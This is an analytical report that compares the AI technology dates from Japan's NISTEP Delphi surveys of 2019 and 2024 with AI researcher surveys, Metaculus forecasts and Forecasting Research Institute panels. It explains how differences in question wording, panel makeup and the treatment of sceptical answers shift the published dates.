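# NISTEP's Delphi forecasts of AI compared with AI researcher surveys and forecasting platforms

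## How does NISTEP's Delphi survey date the future of AI?

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of the country's education and science ministry, runs a large expert survey about every five years. In this survey, the Science and Technology Foresight, thousands of researchers estimate when several hundred listed technologies will become reality. Recent lists include many artificial intelligence (AI) technologies. Outside Japan, the better-known AI forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, such as the one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and the later series by the research group AI Impacts, and from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from its users and scores them once the outcome is known. These surveys and platforms are best known for asking when machines will match humans across most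 or all work, whereas NISTEP asks for two dates for each technology.

The first round of the survey dates from 1971, but the Japanese government set up NISTEP only in 1988. The Canon Institute for Global Studies (CIGS) lists the first four rounds under the Science and Technology Agency (STA), and the first foreign government programme on its list is an American one from 1991. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), a set of slides on the 12th and latest survey, describes the 1970s and 1980s as a catching-up stage, when policy developed from the bottom up and the sectors had to agree on a direction. Since 1996 the government has worked from five-year Science and Technology Basic Plans, and the survey now supplies material for them. According to NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), the 11th round was meant to inform the sixth plan. NISTEP also hopes that funding agencies,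 universities and companies will use the results in their research roadmaps.

The expert panels choose developments that they expect within about thirty years and consider vital for the future. Respondents estimate when each one will happen, rate its importance to Japan and select policy measures. The list is therefore designed for planning and is not a neutral sample of what might happen. The planners have some reason to keep using such lists, since IFENG's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of how past topics turned out, reports that about 70% of topics from the first five surveys had come true at least in part.

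### The Delphi method

The dates come from a Delphi survey, a method that the American research institute RAND developed. Each expert first answers a questionnaire alone. The organizers then show everyone the totals and ask the same questions again. Each expert, still working alone, keeps or changes their earlier answers. In principle the rounds continue until the distribution of answers settles, but NISTEP stops after two. The answers converge because some experts change their minds after seeing what the group thinks.

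NISTEP says the Delphi method keeps rank, authority and group mood from swaying respondents and lets them change their minds freely. It also acknowledges that minority opinions get lost, and mentions the worry that the method is poor at catching breakthroughs. That is a serious concern for AI. In 2019, a respondent who expected fluent conversation with machines within five years was in the minority, and the published date does not show that anyone held this view.

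### The 2019 survey, step by step

The 11th survey had four parts. NISTEP first scanned existing reports, research grants and expert opinion for trends and early signs of change. It then held a workshop where about 100 people described the Japan they wanted by 2040. Next it ran the Delphi survey, and finally it developed scenarios linking the technologies to the desired society.

For the Delphi part, seven subcommittees with 74 experts in total first wrote a list of 702 topics in 59 subfields, looking ahead to 2050. Each topic describes one technology or social change in a sentence. The most relevant field for this report covers information technology, analytics and services. It had 107 topics, 11 of them under the heading "data science and AI".

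NISTEP ran the survey online. Its *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), the preliminary results for that field, reports 6,697 respondents in the first round, from 20 February to 25 March 2019. About a fifth dropped out before the second round, which ran from 16 May to 14 June and had 5,352 respondents.

In the second round, 794 people answered questions in the information technology field. About 69% worked at academic institutions, 22% in companies or elsewhere, and 8% at public research institutes, and 85% mainly did research and development. They were not all AI specialists, since the field also covers computer networks, security, quantum computing and the study of services. Not everyone answered every question, so the number of answers per AI topic ranged from fewer than 80 to 252.

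For every topic the respondents rated its importance to Japan and Japan's international competitiveness, each on a five-step scale that NISTEP converts into a score from −2 to +2. They also gave two dates and, for each date, the policy measures that would help. To give a date, a respondent chose one of ten answers:

- already realized
- 2025 or earlier
- one of five five-year bands, running from 2026–2030 to 2046–2050
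- 2051 or later
- will not be realized
- don't know

Respondents chose a band of years, such as 2026–2030, and did not give an exact year or a probability. For each topic, NISTEP reports the median as a single year, which splits the answers into an earlier and a later half. A published "2028" means that the median answer fell in the 2026–2030 band. The last digit presumably comes from interpolation within the band, so the difference between 2027 and 2028 means little. The median also does not show how many people chose "will not be realized", which would be useful to know for some of the more radical topics.

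The two dates refer to different events in different places. Technological realization can happen anywhere in the world. NISTEP defines it as the moment when the technical conditions are in place, for example because the technology performs as intended, or because researchers in a laboratory can see how to develop it. For a topic about understanding something, it is the moment when the principle has been explained scientifically. The laboratory criterion makes this quite a low bar, since a technology can count as realized before anyone outside the laboratory has used it.

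Social realization comes afterwards and concerns Japan. It means that people there can use the technology as a product or service or, for some topics, that the technology has become widespread. For topics that aren't about technology, it means that a system, an ethical norm or a social consensus has formed. NISTEP also counts results that Japan achieves abroad by leading international activities.

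### What the 2019 respondents expected of AI

The table gives the median dates for the topics in this field that deal most directly with AI, ordered by date of technological realization. The topic wording is a shortened translation from NISTEP.

| Topic in the 2019 survey | Answers | Technological realization (world) | Social realization (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread machine-learning platforms that beginners can use | 208 | 2024 | 2025 |
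| Standard development environments for AI software | 194 | 2024 | 2027 |
| Extracting the desired information from natural images | 217 | 2025 | 2028 |
| Extracting the desired information from free-form text and conversation | 252 | 2026 | 2029 |
| Generating text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 199 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Fast, accurate machine learning from large, noisy and incomplete data | 214 | 2027 | 2029 |
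| Real-time translation of film dialogue | 144 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Malware detection that improves itself through AI | 64 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Secretarial work: budgets, meeting schedules, documents, proposals and reports | 152 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Natural dialogue with people | 242 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Speech recognition and speaker identification at or above human level in natural surroundings | 195 | 2028 | 2030 |
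| Simulation joined with machine learning to predict and control real-world systems | 221 | 2028 | 2030 |
| A theory of why deep learning optimizes and generalizes | 216 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Support for policy planning with big data and AI | 76 | 2028 | 2032 |
| AI and blockchain in education, for lifelong learning | 87 | 2028 | 2032 |
| Automatic drafting and amendment of legal texts | 69 | 2028 | 2033 |
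| AI, connected devices and robots that overcome labor shortages in farming | 83 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Automatic programming, debugging, verification and testing | 115 | 2029 | 2032 |
| About 30% of working-age people not working, because AI can automate most work | 104 | 2032 | 2036 |
| Social consensus on the relationship between people and machines | 77 | 2035 | 2035 |

Most of the purely technical topics are dated between 2024 and 2029, a narrow range for such different topics. Dates cluster similarly across the whole field, where 84 of 107 topics had their most popular technological date in 2026–2030. Respondents gave the same year for a finished theory of deep learning and for natural conversation with a machine, and put automatic programming one year later.

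The survey usually expects a technology to reach Japanese society only two or three years after it works in the laboratory. The gap is longer where law or institutions stand in the way. It is five years for the automatic drafting of legal texts, and 77% of respondents said that social realization of this topic would need new or changed regulation. The longest gap in the field is six years, for everyday payments in cryptocurrency, a topic outside AI. Consensus between people and machines has no gap, presumably because reaching a consensus is already a social event.

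The topics vary widely in precision. The dialogue topic describes a technology that can communicate with people without anything seeming off, but it doesn't specify a judge, a test or a length of conversation. Another topic in the field, on virtual agents that are hard to tell from real humans, is more precise because it specifies exchanges of a few minutes, like those at a reception desk. The programming topic combines several conditions. Software must write, debug, verify and test programs, productivity must leap as a result, and people must be able to search and download the world's open-source modules in one place. A respondent who thought the first condition would be met soon and the last much later had to give one date for both.

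No topic in the field directly covers when a machine will match a human at everything. The topic on 30% of people not working comes closest to the question AI researchers are usually asked, which is when machines will be able to do human work in general. But it combines a capability (AI can automate the majority of work) with a social outcome (about three in ten people of working age do not work), and the outcome might not follow from the capability for reasons of law, income or taste. About half of the respondents selected ethical, legal and social questions as something to deal with before either date. Respondents also gave the topic a low importance score of 0.46, against 1.57 for the farming topic and 1.28 for extracting information from text.

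### The 12th survey

NISTEP collected the next set of answers in 2024. The public call for answers, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), invited researchers and research managers to respond online between 20 June and 31 July, with a second round planned for August and September for those who had answered the first. A panel of 96 experts prepared the list of topics, which had grown to about 836 in 71 subfields, and the horizon had moved to 2055. NISTEP also added AI to the name of the information technology field and created an eighth field, for social problems that cut across the others, which brought in the humanities and social sciences.

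The form changed in ways that affect how to read the dates. According to NISTEP, respondents could choose topics freely across fields and had to rate their expertise on each as high, medium or low. High means, for instance, that the respondent currently works on the subject, and low that they have read specialist literature or heard an expert speak about it. The first date band became "2030 or earlier" and the last dated answer "2056 or later". Everything respondents expected in the next six years therefore fell into one band, which is coarse for a field that moves as fast as AI. The definition of social realization also shifted slightly, from a technology being available in Japan towards it being widely used there.

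NISTEP published the Delphi results in May 2025, according to 黒木 (2025) in *第12回科学技術予測調査*. The overall report followed on 6 March 2026. According to 客観日本's news article on that report, *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, more than 4,700 experts took part in the Delphi survey. The five topics they rated most important, none of them mainly about AI, concern battery recycling, urban flooding, river dikes, weather prediction and protecting infrastructure and devices from intruders.

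AI took up more of the topic list in the 12th survey than before. Kishimoto and Tomizawa of NISTEP searched the institute's database of some 10,000 past topics for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent (岸本 and 富澤 2025, *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*). They found 13 topics in the 1987 survey and 14 in 1992. The count then fell to one in 2005 and none in 2010, before rising to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the 12th survey. Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the two peaks with the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010, and explain that the peaks lag the booms because the panels write their topics some years before the results appear.

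These counts are a rough measure of interest in AI. The 2019 count of 29 omits the topics on dialogue, generated text and images, and speech recognition, which contain neither search term. Because the whole list grew, the share of topics that mention AI rose only from about 4% to about 5%. The count of zero for 2010 is more informative, since a Delphi survey can date only the developments its panels write down, and none of that year's topics mentioned AI by name.

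The content of the topics has changed more than the numbers. The older topics that 岸本 and 富澤 list include a workstation that stands in for a secretary (1987 and 1992), a hybrid intelligence made of chips joined to living cells, and an AI the size of a lunch box (2015). The 12th survey includes general-purpose AI at or above the level of experts, AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment, AI that can explain its judgments, and measures to deal with a "singularity", which here means the birth of an AI that surpasses humans. These topics are much closer to those in surveys of AI researchers, and nothing in the 2019 table corresponds to them.

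For these topics 岸本 and 富澤 list importance scores out of 100, not dates. Their 2019 figures match NISTEP's scores when those are converted from a −2 to +2 scale. For example, the 0.46 for a society in which 30% do not work becomes 62. Preventing the spread of false information scores 85, AI that serves people at an office counter 80, general-purpose expert-level AI 79, measures for the singularity 78 and hypothesis-testing AI 72. The respondents, who answer with Japan's needs in mind, evidently do not consider expert-level AI much more important than the other topics.

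*第12回科学技術予測調査シナリオ調査* (岡村, 小倉 and 黒木, 2025) gives the new survey's years of social realization for eight topics relevant to its scenarios of life around 2050. The one topic that names AI directly describes AI, robots and other advanced technologies creating new jobs, diversifying ways of working and halving average working hours, and is dated 2038. Its importance score of 86 is the highest that 岸本 and 富澤 list for any AI topic in the 12th survey, tied with a topic on drafting and comparing infrastructure designs. The 2019 respondents dated the society in which 30% do not work to 2036. The two topics describe different outcomes, but the new date for a large reduction in work is no earlier than the old one.

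Another of the eight topics can be compared more closely with its 2019 version. In 2019 the panel described a medium that records a person's experiences, including their state of mind, so that others can edit and share them. Respondents expected it in Japanese society by 2033. The new version specifies that this happens in real time and adds foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind current chatbots. 岡村 and colleagues give 2037 as the expected date. The stricter wording may account for some of the delay, but the expected date moved four years later in the five years between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

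## What did AI researchers and forecasting platforms predict?

None of NISTEP's 2019 topics covered a machine that matches people at everything. Researchers have polled computer scientists about when such a machine might arrive since at least 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues how long computers would need to reach adult human intelligence. The most common of the five answers was more than 50 years. At a 2006 conference marking half a century of AI research, 41% of 123 participants said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report both results, along with a larger poll of their own, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

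### Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–2013

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, sent a short online questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. Most of them did theoretical work, and many doubted claims of easy progress. The second group had come to Oxford for two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wanted the field to return to building general AI. The third was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI, taken from a Microsoft database.

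Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term because "AGI" and "singularity" were already associated with particular groups. They later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions most people work in.

Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist, choosing any year from 2012 to 5000 or "never". The table shows the median year for each group.

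| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Replies from the AGI conferences strongly influenced the overall date of 2040, since they made up 72 of the 170. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050, and Müller and Bostrom summarize the result as "2040-2050". About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that the two organized or hosted. The most cited authors are closer to what readers usually mean by "AI experts", but only 29 of them answered.

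Individual answers varied widely. The mean year for a 50% probability was 2081, four decades after the median, because a few respondents chose very distant years. For the 90% question, Müller and Bostrom excluded the 16.5% of respondents who answered "never", which makes the 2075 in the table earlier than it would otherwise be.

They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within 30 years. The AGI group's median for 30 years was 90% and the most cited authors' was 50%, a wider split than over HLMI itself.

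Müller and Bostrom knew that predictions about AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. The median forecast in their own survey was 27 or 28 years ahead.

### The AI Impacts surveys, 2016–2024

Katja Grace led AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", and the latest published results are from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the 2023 results with those of the earlier rounds.

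AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing groups of experts. In 2022 it contacted researchers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 738 responses. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to around 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to respond, and AI Impacts paid respondents. The 15% response rate could still have biased the results, but AI Impacts looked up details of non-respondents and found that most kinds of researcher had replied at similar rates.

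Grace and her colleagues kept the name HLMI but defined it much more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom required only that a machine match a typical person in most professions, regardless of cost. A later date in the AI Impacts surveys therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the respondents were more pessimistic.

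Another set of respondents was asked about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. Both definitions exclude anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern when the technology would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it.

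Each respondent supplied three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, which gives that person's probability F<sub>i</sub>(t) that the event will have happened by year t. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = (F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)) / n

The published "50% date" is the year when this average reaches one half. It can differ considerably from the date the median respondent would give, because a sceptical minority can push it back a long way. If a third of respondents see almost no chance of HLMI this century, for example, the other two thirds must reach 75% on average before the combined curve passes 50%.

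The date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then fell 13 years to 2047 in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. The larger pool of respondents does not explain the drop, since respondents from the added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. The date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027.

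Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2136. That date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, still almost a century away.

Grace and her colleagues also repeated a version of the question about what would follow HLMI. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. These answers were fairly close to those of a decade earlier.

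### The gap between HLMI and full automation

The two AI Impacts dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of many tasks, or perhaps one complicated task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the same should be true of every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or shortly afterwards. But respondents placed FAOL 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023.

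Differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 respondents estimated dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain some of the seven-decade gap, but it could explain all of it only if respondents expected very long interruptions.

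The questions also came in a different order. Before estimating when FAOL would happen, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Respondents often named work close to their own. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the most frequent suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

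The preprint also suggests that respondents may have misread the questions. They may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The second misreading would help explain a date in the next century, because laws, habits and investment all slow adoption.

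Some independent evidence supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. If progress continued at a constant rate, the median answer implied human-level performance in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for FAOL. However, the calculation covers one area of AI at a time, and an area could reach human level long before machines can do every job.

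Someone quoting the 2023 survey could accurately write either "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" or "AI researchers expect full automation by 2116", but most readers would think the two statements described the views of different groups.

### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and change it at any time, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast. Metaculus therefore records a predicted date every day, while AI Impacts has one for each survey.

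Its main question on the subject, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has been open since August 2020. The question has no reference to jobs. A single system must be able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when given suitable robotic hardware
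- average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many fields
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The system must also be unified, so that it could, for instance, talk about the car while building it. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* includes a copy of the rules, which gives three ways to settle the question: a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

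This target differs from HLMI. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a hospital ward, while an AI that did most of the world's office work would fail if it could not assemble the car.

The Metaculus community's median date for general AI has moved back and forth. It was April 2030 around the beginning of 2025 and June 2033 by late October 2025. An archived copy of Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* from March 2026 gives September 2032. A copy of the Metaculus page from the second half of 2026 shows November 2030, and in early December 2026 the median was 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. This was the same month as in the forecast almost two years earlier, but it was now a little over three years away instead of five.

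The uncertainty also narrowed because the late end of the range moved almost nine years earlier. In October 2025, the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. In the second half of 2026, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

In January 2020, the user Anthony (2020) opened an easier companion question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the community's date later moved about 25 years earlier, to January 2026. It has since moved later. The median was December 2026 at around the end of 2024, October 2027 in October 2025 and September 2027 in the second half of 2026. For much of that time, forecasters expected weakly general AI in about two years.

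Another group of forecasters gave a date close to the Metaculus one for general AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for HLMI. The project uses a different definition of HLMI from those above, AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, so physical work is excluded. It calls these timelines "fairly aggressive".

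### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. In a 2022 tournament, it asked about general AI using criteria much like those on Metaculus, including the two-hour Turing test. Since June 2025, it has run a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and it asks members of the public the same questions.

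According to the launch paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's members spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers in the first three. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes.

The panel's latest published AGI dates come from its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor. Members gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year they would expect this,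 assuming it happens.

The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but a slightly earlier year of 2047.

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, somewhere in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the two medians may belong to different people, but it makes the gap between this panel and Metaculus even wider than the gap between their published dates.

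Members also came to expect AI to have a larger impact by 2040. They rated that impact on a ten-level scale from the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

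The earlier *Introducing LEAP*, a summary of the first surveys, reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that writes prizewinning novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer. A reader objected that the summary misreports the answers. The 2026 forecasts give the objection some support, because they imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, nine years later. The scenario differs from the AGI definition, but it is hard to see why the scenario would be so much easier to reach. The panel's ninth survey, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, so it does not resolve the question.

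People who work at a leading AI company expect faster progress than the panel does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's employees see new models early, but they also have a stake in the technology's success. In a 2009 poll, 21 people at an AGI conference, by most standards an optimistic group, gave AI a 50% chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

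### The forecasts side by side

In the table, the AI Impacts dates are the years when the averaged curve reaches 50%, and all the others are medians.

| Who answered | What they dated | When | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 people in four groups (Müller and Bostrom) | HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical human | 2012–2013 | 2040 |
| Authors at two AI conferences (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2016 | 2061 |
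| Same survey | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2016 | 2136 |
| 738 authors at two AI conferences (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI, same definition | 2022 | 2060 |
| Same survey | FAOL, same definition | 2022 | 2164 |
| 2,778 authors at six AI venues (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI, same definition | 2023 | 2047 |
| Same survey | FAOL, same definition | 2023 | 2116 |
| Survey participants (AI Futures Project) | HLMI: every cognitive task, better than humans | 2025 | 2030 |
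| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI: non-physical work, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, same definition and condition | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| About 1,800 forecasters (Metaculus) | Weakly general AI | Second half of 2026 | September 2027 |
| About 1,900 forecasters (Metaculus) | General AI: four tests, including robotics | December 2026 | April 2030 |

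## How much of the difference comes from the question, the panel and the horizon?

NISTEP's 2019 respondents put most AI technologies in the 2020s, while researchers in the AI Impacts surveys put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around the middle of the century. These dates refer to different events, so the gap does not show that either group is more optimistic. The narrower tasks that both groups forecast allow a fairer comparison.

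The table pairs NISTEP's dates for technological realization with the dates for the closest AI Impacts tasks. The 2016 survey's dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the 2023 survey's dates come from a later preprint by Grace and colleagues.

| NISTEP topic (2019) | Median date | Nearest AI Impacts task | Survey | 50% date | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
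| Generating text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 2027 | Writing a high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Partial |
| Same topic | 2027 | Writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Partial |
| Speech recognition and speaker identification at or above human level in natural surroundings | 2028 | Transcribing speech | 2023 | 2033 or earlier | Fairly close |
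| Automatic programming, debugging, verification and testing | 2029 | Writing simple Python code | 2023 | 2033 or earlier | Weak |
| Same topic | 2029 | Building a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Partial |
| Real-time translation of film dialogue | 2027 | Translating languages | 2016 | 2024 | Partial |

The entries for transcription and Python coding are "2033 or earlier" because respondents in 2023 expected nearly all of the 39 tasks within ten years, and Grace and colleagues list neither task among the exceptions.

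None of the pairs matches exactly. An essay is only one kind of text, and NISTEP's topic also covers images and sound. NISTEP's speech topic requires the machine to work out who is speaking as well as what they say. The programming pair matches least well, because a program that can write a simple algorithm does much less than one that also debugs, verifies and tests software and makes programmers far more productive. The payment website is closer to what NISTEP's panel described.

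The standards for success are more alike. In the 2023 survey, a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. NISTEP's technological realization is a similarly low standard.

Where both dates in a pair are exact, they are also a similar number of years after their surveys. The 2016 respondents put the school essay ten years ahead and translation eight years ahead. NISTEP's respondents put text generation and film translation eight years ahead. A few imperfect pairs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the headline dates are decades apart mainly because the surveys covered different things.

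### One best guess or a range of probabilities

A NISTEP respondent who is sure that a technology will arrive in about 2028 ticks the same box as one who thinks 2028 is the most likely date but would not be surprised by 2045. The spread of NISTEP's answers therefore shows how much the experts disagree, but not how unsure each one is. AI Impacts averages its respondents' probability curves, so its result reflects both the disagreement between respondents and each respondent's own uncertainty.

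The two methods also treat sceptics differently. In the AI Impacts surveys, a sceptic's curve counts towards the average like any other. In a NISTEP survey, the sceptic can choose "will not be realized", and the published date then depends on what NISTEP does with that answer. Suppose that 100 experts answer a question about one topic as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Experts |
|---|---|
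| 2025 or earlier | 16 |
| 2026–2030 | 22 |
| 2031–2035 | 10 |
| 2036–2040 | 12 |
| 2041 or later | 10 |
| Will not be realized | 20 |
| Don't know | 10 |

If the answers are spread evenly within each band, the median is

L + 5 × (n/2 − c) / f

where L is the first year of the band that contains the middle answer, n is the number of answers counted, c is the number in earlier bands and f is the number in the band itself. There are three plausible ways to count:

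- Dropping both "will not be realized" and "don't know" leaves 70 answers. The median is 2026 + 5 × (35 − 16)/22, or 2030.
- Keeping "will not be realized" as later than any date gives 90 answers. The median is 2031 + 5 × (45 − 38)/10, or 2034.
- Treating "don't know" as late too gives 100 answers. The median is 2036 + 5 × (50 − 48)/12, or 2036.

The date moves by six years although no expert has changed their mind.

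NISTEP used the first rule, which gives the earliest date, in its 10th survey in 2014. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) explains that the median comes only from respondents who chose "will be realized" and then named a year. This also excludes anyone who answered "already realized", which makes the date slightly later. NISTEP describes the dates from the 2019 survey only as medians. It probably left out "will not be realized" and "don't know" again, since neither answer supplies a year, but it may have counted "already realized", which was now listed with the bands.

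A NISTEP date is therefore most likely an estimate of when something will happen if it happens at all, much like the Forecasting Research Institute's date for AGI, which assumes arrival before 2100. This condition hardly matters for a topic such as film translation, because few experts would say it will never happen. It could matter a great deal for a topic such as a society in which 30% of working-age people do not work.

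### How the wording moves the dates

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning half its respondents fixed-years questions, which ask how likely an event is within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half received fixed-probabilities questions, which ask when the chance of the event will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with a settled view should give the same probability curve either way.

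The two wordings of the question produced different forecasts in the 2023 survey. The fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years ahead, at roughly 2040, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years ahead, at roughly 2057. The published estimate of 2047 gives both groups equal weight because Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern.

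This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. The wording does not explain that drop, however, because both surveys combined the two kinds of question. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

The wording complicates comparisons with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only fixed-probability questions, which probably explains some of the gap between their date of 2040 and the 2016 AI Impacts survey's 2061. Their easier definition of HLMI should explain some of the rest. NISTEP also asks for a date rather than a probability, so its question is closer to the wording that produces earlier answers, although it never mentions a 50% chance.

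*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from 2019, the year of NISTEP's 11th survey, that used a definition between these two. It requires machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the AI Impacts definition of human-level machine intelligence requires every task. The last 10% could take a long time, since it would contain the tasks hardest for machines.

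The largest wording effect is the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in 2023, and no difference between panels described below is as large.

### Who answered

NISTEP and AI Impacts recruit experts differently. NISTEP described three groups of respondents in material for a ministry committee in May 2019. The first was about 2,000 specialists it had already appointed as advisers. The second was members of about 80 academic societies and similar bodies, chosen for their relevance to the topics. The third and widest group included about 130,000 people on researchmap, a Japanese database of researchers, and members of business associations. AI Impacts instead wrote to a fixed list of published authors. In 2016 it contacted 1,634, and 352 replied.

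AI Impacts has a list of the people it invites, so it can compare those who reply with those who do not. Grace and colleagues found only small differences between the two groups in 2016. NISTEP cannot make this check because it recruits through an open call. Metaculus has even less control over who takes part, since its forecasters also choose which questions to answer.

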